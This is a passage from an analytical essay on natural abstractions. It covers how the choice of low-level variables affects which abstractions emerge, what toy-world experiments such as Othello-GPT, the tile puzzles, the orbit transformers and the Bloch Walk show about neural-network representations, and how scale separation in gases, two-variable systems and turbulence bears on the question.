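Wentworth answered the objection in the comments on the 2023 review. He thinks the local, causal structure of the universe strongly favours one way of dividing it into parts. In his view, it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, and an evolving agent's senses will not usually deliver such mixtures. People can still describe each patch in different ways, but he says this makes no difference to the abstractions.

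Wentworth is right about descriptions within a patch. If someone replaces x₁ with its cube, the new variable carries exactly as much information about the side as x₁ did, and it is still independent of x₂ given the side. The same holds for any reversible change to x₁ alone or x₂ alone. A description in terms of centre and separation mixes the two particles, so he can reject it if the particles are far apart.

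One of the review's authors replied that it is perfectly reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. He also doubted that banning long-range mixing would be enough, since many overlapping local changes can add up to one that involves many variables.

Even a single round of local changes can be enough to remove redundancy. Suppose fifty thermometers in a row each show the room's temperature plus their own small error, and the fifty readings are replaced with the first reading and the 49 differences between neighbours. Each new variable involves at most two adjacent thermometers, but the room's temperature cancels out of every difference and remains only in the first reading, so it is no longer redundant. Video compression often stores the changes between successive frames in much the same way.

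The temperature survives if the thermometers are grouped into five patches of ten and each patch is stored as its first reading and nine differences. So Wentworth's reply works only if the patches are fixed in advance and variables are redefined only within them. Requiring each new variable to depend on a small neighbourhood is not enough.

Locality gives less guidance about how large the patches should be. Wentworth and Lorell discuss a die of unknown bias rolled 1,000 times. If each roll is a separate part, their error bound is poor because it grows with the number of parts. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other. This is a sensible way to get a better bound, but a learner might not group the rolls that way.

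Spirtes gives a physical argument for preferring the two particles' positions to C and D in his own example. Each position belongs to a separate region of space, while C and D each belong to both regions. Changing C without changing D would require both particles to move in a coordinated way at the same instant, and no signal could travel between them fast enough to arrange that reliably. But he doesn't think this settles the general problem, because variables often don't occupy separate regions. IQ and an authoritarian personality are properties of the same person, and GDP and inflation are properties of the same economy.

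How much locality helps to justify a choice of low-level variables depends on the toy world's rules. If each cell of a grid responds only to its neighbours, the builder can use those rules to justify dividing the grid into patches. A blueprint that lists an object's colour, shape and position has no such spatial layout. The pixels of the rendered image have one only because the builder chose to draw the scene as a picture.

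### Do possible interventions pick them out?

Another reply is that the right variables are the ones an agent can change separately, but whether a change leaves the other variables alone depends on which variables are on the list. In Spirtes's system, suppose the particles are at P₁ = 2 and P₂ = 3, so that C = 7 and D = 8. Moving the first particle to 0 and leaving the second alone changes C to 3 and D to 6. Changing C to 4 and leaving D alone moves the first particle from 2 to 0 and the second from 3 to 4. Each intervention changes one variable in one description and two in the other.

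One can try to break the tie with facts about what agents can do. A hand can usually move one particle more easily than it can change C while holding D fixed. Woodward notes that such facts needn't be arbitrary, because physics explains why creatures of our size can measure and control the pressure of a gas but not most other quantities we could define for it. This is a good reason to expect agreement among agents with similar bodies of similar size, but a weaker reason to expect it from a network trained only on recordings, or from an agent that can move both particles together by switching on a field.

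Spirtes adds that people often don't know which variable their action changes. In his example, doctors once measured only total cholesterol, which combines LDL and HDL cholesterol. LDL causes heart attacks, while HDL prevents them. A drug that raises the total does harm if it raises LDL and good if it raises HDL by the same amount, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, proposes that an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* gives a similar test for a variable: its effect should be the same however the low-level details produce its value.

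These tests give a good reason to reject total cholesterol. But they give no reason to prefer describing two particles by their positions or by their centre and separation, because converting one pair into the other loses nothing. If the centre m is 12 and the separation d is 1, the particles must be at 11.5 and 12.5. The tests can show that a summary is bad once someone has supplied the low-level variables, but the objection is about those variables.

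### What two minds must already share

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't remove this dependence on the choice of variables. It guarantees that a natural latent can be worked out from any other mind's explanation of the same two parts, but it assumes that the two minds make the same predictions about the parts, that each has variables that make the parts independent, and that both divide what they observe into the same X₁ and X₂. The paper calls the last assumption crucial, and the two particles show why. Suppose Alice uses positions and explains them with the side s, while Bob uses centre and separation. Bob's two variables are already independent, so he needs no internal variable to explain how they are related. Alice and Bob agree on every prediction about the particles, and s is an excellent natural latent over the positions, but Alice can't recover it from Bob's explanation because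 his explanation is empty. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Bob's explanation contains nothing that makes the positions independent. He can easily compute the side from m, but the theorem gives no reason to expect him to have a concept of it.

However, the assumption requires only that Alice and Bob share one division, which does not have to cover everything they observe. They might divide by time instead of by particle. Suppose the particles stay on the same side while the noise changes completely between one moment and a much later one. Let X₁ be the whole state at the earlier moment and X₂ the whole state at the later one. The side is then a natural latent between the two times, as the energy was for the bouncing balls. Converting positions into centre and separation at each moment now changes only the variables within each part, so the side is still a natural latent.

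Wentworth and Lorell expect a natural latent of this kind wherever part of a system's state is conserved over some period and the rest gets thoroughly scrambled. For toy worlds, this is probably the best available answer to the objection, because it protects the result against every reversible change of coordinates at a single moment. It does not protect the result for a learner that receives differences between frames, because that learner's coordinates mix the two times. Splitting the variables by time also puts everything that lasts into a single latent. If the world contains two unrelated pairs of particles, the latent combines both sides without marking them as facts about two different objects.

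In most experiments with neural networks, the input divides the world into the same low-level variables for every network. Each network receives the same grid of pixels, and many designs process neighbouring pixels together. If such networks converge on the same abstractions, the experiment shows that they do so given that grid, but not whether minds that divide the world differently would also converge.

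### Re-encoding the simulator's state

Any builder can find out how much a result depends on the simulator's variables by writing the same state in other coordinates and repeating the analysis. The builder should first change each part separately, for example by replacing x₁ with its cube. The natural latents should not change at all, so if they do, the fault is in the estimate or the score. The next step is to mix the parts. For two particles, the simplest way is to rotate the axes by an angle θ:

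y₁ = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ and y₂ = −x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ.

The noise in y₁ and y₂ is still independent with a standard deviation of 1, so only the distance between the two sides changes. At 45 degrees, y₁ and y₂ are the centre and the separation, apart from a change of scale.

| Rotation | Average size of y₁ | Average size of y₂, given the side | Wrong guesses of the side from y₂ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
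| 0° | 10 | 10 | fewer than 1 in 10²³ |
| 30° | 13.7 | 3.7 | about 1 in 8,000 |
| 40° | 14.1 | 1.2 | 11 percent |
| 45° | 14.1 | 0 | 50 percent |

The side survives changes of variables better than the original example suggests. If the coordinates are rotated by a random angle, there is a 73 percent chance that an observer could read the side from either new variable alone with at most about one error in 740. Adding particles makes the side even easier to recover. If fifty particles are all on the same side, and their fifty coordinates are randomly rotated and the new variables divided into two parts of 25, either part will almost certainly reveal the side. The abstraction disappears under special changes that physicists like, such as the one to a centre of mass and relative positions. A builder should therefore try the standard alternatives from physics and signal processing as well as random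 ones.

Random mixing can also create latents. Suppose 25 of the particles are all on one side, the other 25 are also all on one side, and the two groups' sides are chosen independently. If each part contains one group, the parts share no information. After a random rotation, each part almost certainly reveals both groups' sides, so the natural latent grows from zero to two bits. A builder who checked only whether the old abstractions survived would miss the new latent, so the comparison has to measure how uncertain the old latent is given the new one and how uncertain the new one is given the old.

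The same check works on learners. The builder trains new networks on the re-encoded observations, fits a new readout to each, and tests whether the readout can still extract the abstraction. A network may do worse only because its architecture suits the original pixels, so it helps to include an architecture that makes no assumption about which inputs are neighbours.

The builder should state in advance which re-encodings of the low-level variables count as reasonable, because choosing them afterwards can make almost any abstraction pass or fail. For example, if the world's rules are local, the builder can rule out re-encodings that mix distant patches, since these may be an unfair test. An abstraction that appears only in the simulator's original coordinates might still be natural, but the builder must then justify those coordinates without appealing to the abstraction they produced.

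## Whether a built world can contradict its builder

A builder who re-encodes a simulator's state still has to think of the alternatives. Sometimes a learner finds a description the builder did not think of, so the toy world returns more than somebody put in. How much this matters depends on how the learner's description differs from the builder's. The learner may store the builder's variable in an unexpected form, rely on a different variable, or predict well without using the law that generated the data.

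### Surprise and confoundment

Mary Morgan's *Experiments versus models* (2005) distinguishes two ways a result in economics can be unexpected. A mathematical model can surprise the economist who built it, because she often can't foresee what it will do. But she chose everything that went into it, so she can in principle trace any result back to her own assumptions. A laboratory experiment involves real people, who may do something that no existing theory explains, and such a result confounds the economist as well as surprising her.

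Morgan's main example is a classroom market that Edward Chamberlin ran in the 1940s. He gave each participant a card stating the most they could pay as a buyer or the least they could accept as a seller, and let them bargain in pairs. He had taken the numbers from a standard model of supply and demand, which predicted a price and a number of sales. The average price was lower than predicted and the number of sales higher, and Chamberlin came to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium. If his rules had forced everyone to trade at the predicted price, the result would have agreed with the theory without testing it.

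Morgan therefore thinks the designer of an experiment should ask where the participants can act independently. If the rules are too strict, the participants merely carry out the theory. Models have a similar problem, which she calls "built-in justification", following Marcel Boumans. A modeller can put so much known behaviour into a model that it is bound to fit. This is close to the circularity argument.

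The world in a toy-world test is a model in Morgan's sense, because it consists of code. The learner is not, because the convergence claim is partly about neural networks and the test uses a real one, just as Chamberlin's participants were real people. So a toy-world test can confound an experimenter about learners, but not about nature, because nature is not part of the test.

A network can contradict the experimenter even though the experimenter wrote its training code. That code specifies a training procedure, not the representation that results, and the experimenter could repeat every step of the arithmetic without being able to explain the result. A more serious worry is that the setup may largely determine what the network learns. If the builder has made one summary far easier to learn than any other, then the network, like a trader who has to accept the predicted price, has little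 chance of contradicting the prediction.

### Othello: the wrong encoding

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as E3 and D3, with no information about colours, flipped discs or even the fact that the squares form a grid.

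Training reduced the share of the network's top predictions that were illegal moves from 93.29 percent to 0.01 percent. Li and colleagues also trained a network on data that left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 percent of the time, so it could not simply have memorised the games.

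They then used probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the network's internal activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, was wrong on at least 20 percent of squares. That was only slightly better than its error rate of about 27 percent on an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer was wrong on only 1.7 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

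Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation in the same network after all. The network's activations encode whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe for these labels was right on 99.6 percent of squares, compared with about 75 percent for a linear probe for colours.

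The labels matter because a linear probe that can tell "mine" from "yours" can still fail to tell black from white. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black if m · t = +1 and white if m · t = −1. A linear probe can compute m + t, but this equals 2 or −2 for black discs and 0 for white ones, so no single cut-off separates the colours. A probe with one extra layer can separate them. Over a whole game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the others would be right about 75 percent of the time, and the linear colour probe did no better.

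A probe can also find information that a network doesn't use. To check for this, Nanda and colleagues changed the activations, for example by pushing them in the "mine" direction for a square that held an opponent's disc. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 with the original activations. The network therefore uses the encoding to choose moves.

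The same study found two other things that one wouldn't guess from the rules. The network encodes which discs have just flipped, even though a transformer doesn't update a board one move at a time as a person would. And from about the middle of the game, it often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, so the board is only part of how the network works. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler shortcuts may work once few squares are empty.

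Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. When trained on the full set of synthetic games, all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1 percent of the time. With only 2,000 games, the models that had no earlier training on language were wrong between 36 and 74 percent of the time. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates of 2.8 to 5.5 percent even on the full set. They also found that the models' internal representations were similar, which makes it unlikely that Othello-GPT was a fluke. But this comparison of whole representations doesn't show whether each model encodes ownership or colour.

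Li and colleagues were right to expect a representation of the board, but they assumed an encoding of the discs that did not match the one the network used.

### Matched statistics: the wrong variable

In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) asked whether networks trained on rule-based puzzles learn the rule. Their puzzle is a 7 by 7 grid of covered tiles, with one red tile showing. The player uncovers tiles one at a time and tries to find all the red ones while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. Eight rules determine which patterns of red tiles can occur. They include symmetry, rectangles, tree shapes and zigzags.

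Suppose a rule says that the red tiles always form one solid rectangle. Only 784 of the about 563 trillion ways to colour 49 tiles red or blue fit this rule, and four numbers, the positions of the rectangle's top, bottom, left and right edges, describe each board completely. If a player has found red tiles in columns 3 to 5 of row 2 and a blue tile in column 6 of that row, knowing the rule lets the player infer that every tile in column 6 is blue. A player who knows only that neighbouring tiles usually match might still try column 6 in row 3 after finding a red tile next to it.

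For each rule, Kumar and colleagues made a second set of boards with similar statistics but no rule behind them. They trained a neural network to predict a hidden tile from the other 48. Then they started from a random board, hid one tile at a time, and recoloured it according to the network's predicted probability, passing over the whole board 20 times. The resulting boards matched the originals in the numbers of red tiles, matching neighbours, and matching groups of three, except for small differences in the pyramid and symmetry boards.

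The learners were recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps. Kumar and colleagues trained separate networks on each rule and on each matched set, then tested them on new boards. People played the same test boards without any training. Scores counted the blue tiles uncovered, adjusted for how well a simple strategy of clicking next to red tiles did on the same board.

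People did better on the rule-based boards than on the matched ones, and the networks did the reverse. On the rule-based boards, people beat the networks for seven of the eight rules. On the matched boards, the networks did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. Kumar and colleagues think these results suggest that people use the rules, while the networks learn statistical patterns that accompany them. In several examples, the network confidently chose a tile that broke the rule, while most people chose one that fitted it.

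The builders assumed that the relevant variable was the rule, or the short description of each board that the rule allows, but this assumption failed. The rule was in the data, but the networks gained less from it than people did.

The explanation is less certain than the result. A neural network produced the matched boards, so their regularities are easy for a neural network to pick up, which may have given the networks an advantage on those boards. People had also seen rectangles, trees and symmetrical patterns all their lives, while the networks saw only the training boards. Some of the difference between people and networks may therefore come from experience rather than from how each forms abstractions. Even so, the experiment provides evidence about people, which most toy-world tests lack.

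### Planetary orbits: the wrong law

The builder of a physical simulation has less choice over the law, because it has to be the real one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next. They left out the planets' pull on one another because it is small. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

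They then tested whether the network had picked up Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. First they gave the network 1 percent of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, trained it further on these, and asked for the rest. Its answers were poor. Next they trained it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions.

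A search for the network's force law produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when applied to a model given the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on separate rules of thumb rather than one law.

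The test may have caused part of the failure. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's own mass, but a light planet follows almost the same path whatever its mass. The sun's wobble could reveal the mass, but even Jupiter moves the sun around a circle only about 0.01 AU across, which is less than the width of one bin. So the network had little chance of learning the masses of most planets, while the comparison model received them directly. This can't explain the whole failure, because a network that had learned the law could have used the 1 percent of known forces in our solar system to work out each planet's mass.

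*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler simulation, in which a single planet moves around a fixed sun, and found that three design choices change the outcome.

The first choice is the use of bins. A transformer starts with no information about which bins are neighbours and has to learn this from the data. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had trained and found that a linear readout of position from its bins had an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. In a smaller experiment with waves, the error followed the formula

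1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to make up for it. A network that can't tell how far apart two positions are will struggle to work out a force that depends on distance.

Using exact coordinates avoids this problem but lets small errors build up. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so the errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. The second choice was therefore to add moderate random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle errors. With this change, exact coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data tested.

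The third choice, how many past positions the network can use, affected whether a linear probe could read the planet's orbit or the force more accurately. With 100 positions, the probe's R² was about 0.998 for the size, shape and orientation of the elliptical orbit and about 0.9 for the force. With only two positions, it was about 0.9 for the ellipse and about 0.999 for the force. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian, after the astronomer who described the orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian.

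The reason is that two positions leave only the force to work out. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t) · Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term corrects for the acceleration a, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. In the simulation's units, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has an acceleration of 1, so with a time step of 0.2 the straight-line prediction is off by about 0.04. At radius 2 it is off by about 0.01, a quarter as much, by the inverse-square law. A network given two positions can't predict well without this correction, but one given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and follow it.

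Liu and colleagues chose a memory of exactly two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs exactly two. They describe the preference for recent positions as a general assumption that requires little knowledge of physics, which is true of a short memory in general but not of this specific length. As with FactoMap, which did best when its users specified the shape of the factor space, the network found the intended answer after its builders had supplied some information about that answer. The short memory also made the Newtonian network's predictions less accurate than those of networks with longer memories.

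The builders' assumption about the law failed in that accurate prediction didn't require the law, but this isn't evidence against natural abstractions. Suppose X₁ is an early stretch of an orbit and X₂ a much later one. Either stretch is enough to work out the ellipse and the planet's timing, so a natural latent over the two should contain both. The force is different at almost every moment. Newton's law is the same in every solar system, so it isn't a variable that distinguishes one orbit from another. The theory would therefore suggest that a network with a long memory should have Kepler's description, and the network with 100 positions did.

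### Hidden states without a finite list

Builders of toy worlds often generate data from a machine with hidden states. A hidden Markov model, for example, moves at random among a fixed list of states and produces a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can't know the current state, but can keep a probability for each state and update it after every symbol.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested networks on sequences from processes that no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate exactly. One of these processes, the Bloch Walk, produces the symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3. A single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can generate it exactly. The sequences are ordinary random data, and no quantum computer is involved.

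Two numbers, x and z, are enough to make the best possible predictions. Both start at zero, and the probabilities of the next symbol are

P(0) = 0.25 + 0.069z, P(1) = 0.25 − 0.069z,
P(2) = 0.25 + 0.069x, P(3) = 0.25 − 0.069x.

If the first symbol is 0, z rises to 0.27, so the probability of another 0 rises from 25 to 26.9 percent. If the next symbol is 2, x rises to 0.27 and z drops to −0.26, which reverses the effect of the earlier 0 and lowers the probability of a 0 to 23.2 percent. The pair (x, z) can take infinitely many values, so a finite list of states can only approximate them.

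Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network to predict the next symbol. They then looked for a linear map from the activations to the two-number description (x, z) and, for comparison, to a conventional approximation with 64 states, one for every possible combination of the last three symbols. Each layer had 64 units, enough to represent this approximation. For the transformer and one of the recurrent networks, they also checked whether the map preserved the angles between pairs of states. The R² for the angles was 0.99 to 1.00 with the two-number description and 0.42 to 0.56 with the 64-state approximation. Untrained networks fitted the two-number description poorly.

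This result is less remarkable for the Bloch Walk than it sounds, because any network that predicts the next symbol accurately must contain both x and z, or something very close to them. By the formulas above, P(0) − P(1) is proportional to z and P(2) − P(3) is proportional to x. Another of their processes, FRDN, is a better test. It has only two symbols, and its state takes three numbers to describe, but the probability of the next symbol gives only one of them. The networks represented the full state there too, so they had kept information that matters only for later symbols.

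The builders wrote the compact descriptions themselves and predicted from theory that the networks would represent them, so the networks did not find something simpler than what the builders wrote. None of the builders' own assumptions failed, but the result contradicts one that many other builders would make about encoding, namely that a hidden state must be one item on a finite list.

The experiment shows that a network can be independent of how the builder wrote the program. Many different machines, including a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states, can generate the same sequences, and training a network on the sequences gives it no information about which machine produced them. Riechers and colleagues argue that the most compact set of predictive states depends only on the sequences, and is unique up to a linear change of coordinates. The data therefore determine x and z as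 a pair but not individually, because any reversible mixture of the two would describe the process equally well, as with the mixtures of size and brightness in the work of Locatello and colleagues.

### Is "mine" and "yours" only a recoded rulebook?

A sceptic can accept the Othello result and still deny that the network found anything new. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" and "yours" into black and white. The rules are even written in these terms, since players must trap the *opponent's* discs. Swapping the colour of every disc and whose turn it is leaves the legal moves unchanged, so a network that encodes ownership can use one set of rules for both players. The game always had this symmetry, although nobody had listed it as a variable.

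The sceptic is right about this case. In Morgan's terms, the result was a surprise rather than a confoundment, because the rules can explain it completely. It shows independence from the labels Li and colleagues chose for their probes, but not from their choice of game. A person also had to think of ownership before any probe could find it.

Vafa and colleagues used a different test, which doesn't depend on how a network encodes the board. They trained their own networks on Othello, then trained them further on small datasets that gave each board a random label of 0 or 1. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two games that lead to the same board, whether it encodes colour or ownership. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. A transformer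 with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

Learning Othello had therefore given the network no advantage on this test. The networks were especially likely to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same legal moves. This departs further from the builders' expectations than "mine" and "yours" did, because the set of legal moves contains less information than the board, and nobody can reconstruct the board from it. It is still easy to explain, since the training task rewarded only legal moves. It doesn't contradict the finding that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to choose moves, because a network can use a representation for one task without relying on it when it learns another.

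The tile game's result is more independent of its builders than Othello's, because nothing in the builders' rules implies that networks would do worse on boards that follow those rules. Of these experiments, it is the closest to Chamberlin's market. However, the scores show only that the networks used the rule less than people did, and do not identify the variable the networks used instead.

The orbit networks were independent of the builders' law but still depended on the builders' design. Ellipses follow from Newton's law, so the alternative description was implicit in the simulation, and astronomers have known it since the seventeenth century. The builder can also switch between the two descriptions by changing how many past positions the network sees. The networks for the hidden-state processes were independent of the particular program that generated the data, but they did what the builders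 had predicted.

The Othello, orbit and hidden-state experiments were also limited in how far they could contradict the experimenters, because the experimenters supplied the targets for the probes or the ingredients for the formulas. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probing requires knowing in advance what to look for. If a network had used a variable that nobody had listed, the experimenters would have seen only a poor score, which a badly trained network could also have produced.

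## Clean separation of scales in simulations and its absence in much real data

A toy world that leaves its learners free to contradict the builder can still be much easier than the real world. Many toy worlds have scale separation, a wide gap between the time or length scales of the details and those of the summary. The details die out long before the summary changes, so learners that ignore the details have few options for what to keep. A lot of real data has no such gap, and critics doubt that results from toy worlds with scale separation will carry over to it.

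### Why a gas is a favourable example

The standard example of a natural abstraction, which Wentworth and Lorell also use, is a gas in a sealed, insulated box. As with the bouncing balls in Wentworth's 2021 post, collisions soon wipe out all information useful for prediction except the energy, the volume and the number of particles.

A one-litre box of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. Each collides about seven billion times a second, and each collision magnifies a small error in the molecule's direction by a factor of a hundred or more. An error of one part in 10^20 therefore ruins a prediction of the molecule's path after about ten collisions, which take less than two nanoseconds. Differences in pressure cross the box at the speed of sound, in about 0.3 milliseconds. Differences in temperature last longest, for most of a minute if nothing stirs the air. After that only the three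 numbers are left, and they stay the same while the box remains sealed and insulated.

Because the gaps are so wide, observers don't have to agree on how far ahead to look. One who predicts an hour ahead and one who predicts a day ahead need the same three numbers. Observers predicting one microsecond and ten microseconds ahead would both track the pattern of pressure and temperature and ignore the individual molecules.

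Nate Soares (2023), in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, explains the appeal of the gas example by asking how well anyone could predict the velocity of particle number 57 after a long time. Someone who knew the starting state precisely enough and could simulate every collision could calculate it. Everyone else, including a superintelligence, can do no better than the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each velocity from the average energy. Being slightly cleverer doesn't help, because there is no further quantity, no "double-energy", that would improve the prediction a little. So we would expect very different minds to share the concept of energy.

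Soares hopes that concepts such as "tree" and "window" work in a similar way, but he doesn't think Wentworth's mathematics shows it. The width of a window isn't a conserved quantity, and the world around it isn't in equilibrium. The theorem he examined applied only to infinitely many variables, and there are only finitely many windows. He also found a case in which the information shared in the infinite system differs from the limit of the information shared in ever larger finite systems, so the infinite result can mislead even about very large systems. He guesses that a definition loose enough to include windows will allow a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and objectives will determine which of them it uses. Wentworth replied that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations.

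The later theorem by Wentworth and Lorell partly addresses this complaint, because it covers a finite number of parts and tolerates small errors. But someone still has to show that a particular system satisfies the theorem's conditions with small errors, which is easy for a gas and much harder for a system whose details fade about as slowly as its summary.

### A gear at two distances

In *Natural Abstractions*, Lang, Chan and Jenner raise a related problem about distance. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, an early result, concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. In the limit described by the theorem, the only information left about the first variable is what passes from each variable to the next without further loss. But at any finite point along the chain, some of the remaining information may still be lost later.

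Lang, Chan and Jenner give the example of a gear. Its rotational velocity matters to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy it is irrelevant and noise has washed it out. The same happens over time, since nobody at the heat death of the universe could work out how fast the gear had been turning. The infinite limit therefore discards the abstraction that the gear was supposed to illustrate. They think most interesting abstractions exist at finite distances, and they ask whether these come in clearly separable levels or change smoothly from one level to the next.

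Two invented systems, each with 20 variables, show the difference. In both, a variable is useful for prediction only up to its own lifetime. In the first system, ten variables last a microsecond and ten last a week, so an observer needs the same ten long-lived variables to predict a minute ahead or a day ahead. In the second system, each variable lasts twice as long as the one before, from 1 second up to about six days. An observer needs 14 variables to predict a minute ahead, 8 to predict an hour ahead and 3 to predict a day ahead.

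Each of these summaries is an objective fact about the second system, but nothing in the system favours one over the others. Two perfect learners with different horizons would form different summaries. This contradicts the idea of a single right summary. It is consistent with Wentworth's weaker version of convergence, in which learners use subsets of the same abstractions, because the 3 variables are among the 8 and the 8 are among the 14.

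Some real systems have separable levels, occasionally because engineers built them that way. Lang, Chan and Jenner mention a computer, which people can describe as electrons, voltages or logic. Chip designers keep each voltage close to one of two values so that small variations don't affect the logic. A gear's levels also differ widely in timescale, since its atoms vibrate about 10^13 times a second while the whole gear may turn only a few times.

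### What happens to a variable that someone leaves out

The effect of narrowing the gap is easiest to see in a system small enough to solve exactly:

dx/dt = −x + y

dy/dt = (x/2 − y)/ε

Here x is the slow variable we want to predict, and y is the detail. The constant ε (in this section, a ratio of time scales rather than an error bound) sets how quickly y responds. If ε is tiny, y moves almost at once to x/2 and stays close to it. Replacing y with x/2 then gives dx/dt = −x/2, which predicts that x decays at a rate of 0.5.

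The exact solution is a sum of two decaying parts, whose rates r satisfy

εr² − (1 + ε)r + 1/2 = 0.

The table gives both rates for three values of ε. It also gives the value of x at time 2 when x starts at 1 and y starts at 0 or 1. The simplified equation predicts 0.368 in every case.

| ε | True slow rate | Fast rate | x at time 2, if y starts at 0 | x at time 2, if y starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
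| 0.01 | 0.498 | 100.5 | 0.368 | 0.372 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 10.5 | 0.366 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 0.293 | 1.71 | 0.295 | 0.665 |

Dropping y is harmless when ε = 0.01, but when ε = 1 it makes the predicted rate of decay about 70 percent too high, and the starting value of y more than doubles the answer.

Solving the second equation for y and putting the result into the first shows where y has gone:

dx/dt = −x(t) + (1/2ε) ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−s)/ε) x(s) ds + y(0) e^(−t/ε)

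The equation no longer contains y as a variable, but it has two new terms. The integral acts as a memory, making the present change in x depend on past values of x. About 95 percent of the memory's weight falls on the most recent 3ε units of time. With ε = 0.01, x decays by only about 1.5 percent in that time, so its present value is a good substitute for its recent past. With ε = 1, it decays by more than half. The last term depends on y's starting value, which an observer who sees only x doesn't know. With one hidden variable, this term is a single unknown number that fades away, but with millions it fluctuates and looks like noise.

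Physicists call the general version of this result the Mori–Zwanzig formalism. *Mori-Zwanzig Formalisms* describes the chosen large-scale variable as following its own law, which depends on the variable's history and on noise from the omitted details. The law is simple only if the memory is short, meaning that only recent history matters. *Systematic derivation of hybrid coarse-grained models* (2018), which is about simplified models of matter, assumes a short memory to make the calculation easier. It notes that researchers have repeatedly questioned this assumption for systems in which sound takes about as long to spread as the simplified variables take to change.

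A learner can sometimes still predict without a gap between scales. *Optimal prediction and the Mori–Zwanzig representation of irreversible processes* (Chorin, Hald and Kupferman, 2000) uses the Mori–Zwanzig formalism to improve a method that compensates for missing detail with prior statistical information. In the two-variable system, a learner that sees only x can predict well at any ε if it remembers enough of the past. But its summary then includes earlier values of x, which makes it a different abstraction from x alone.

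A single number still summarises the system at late times, after the fast part has faded. With ε = 0.01 this number is proportional to 99.5x + y, so it is effectively x. With ε = 1 it is proportional to 0.71x + y, so y, the supposed detail, counts for more than x, the supposed summary. There is also less time to use the number. By the time the fast part has shrunk a hundredfold relative to the slow part, the slow part still has 98 percent of its original size when ε = 0.01, but only 39 percent when ε = 1.

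### Turbulence and half-resolved storms

In a turbulent fluid, large eddies break up into smaller and smaller ones until viscosity stops the smallest. In 1941, Andrey Kolmogorov predicted that between the largest and smallest sizes, energy falls smoothly as the −5/3 power of the wavenumber (the number of waves per metre). In 1985, Nastrom and Gage published a spectrum of the winds recorded on more than 6,900 airline flights. It followed this slope at wavelengths from a few kilometres to a few hundred, and was steeper at longer wavelengths. The energy in the −5/3 range came from a more complicated process than Kolmogorov's cascade, but the spectrum had no empty band of wavelengths separating weather from detail.

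Under the −5/3 law, an eddy half as large as another lasts about 0.63 times as long. So wherever an observer draws the line between summary and detail, the eddies just below it change almost as slowly as those just above. In the two-variable system's terms, ε is about 0.6. For ε to be 0.01, there would have to be a thousandfold range of sizes with no eddies. The energy is also spread across sizes. If the law holds from the largest eddies down, those less than a tenth as large as the largest contain 22 percent of the energy, and those less than about 35 percent as large contain half.

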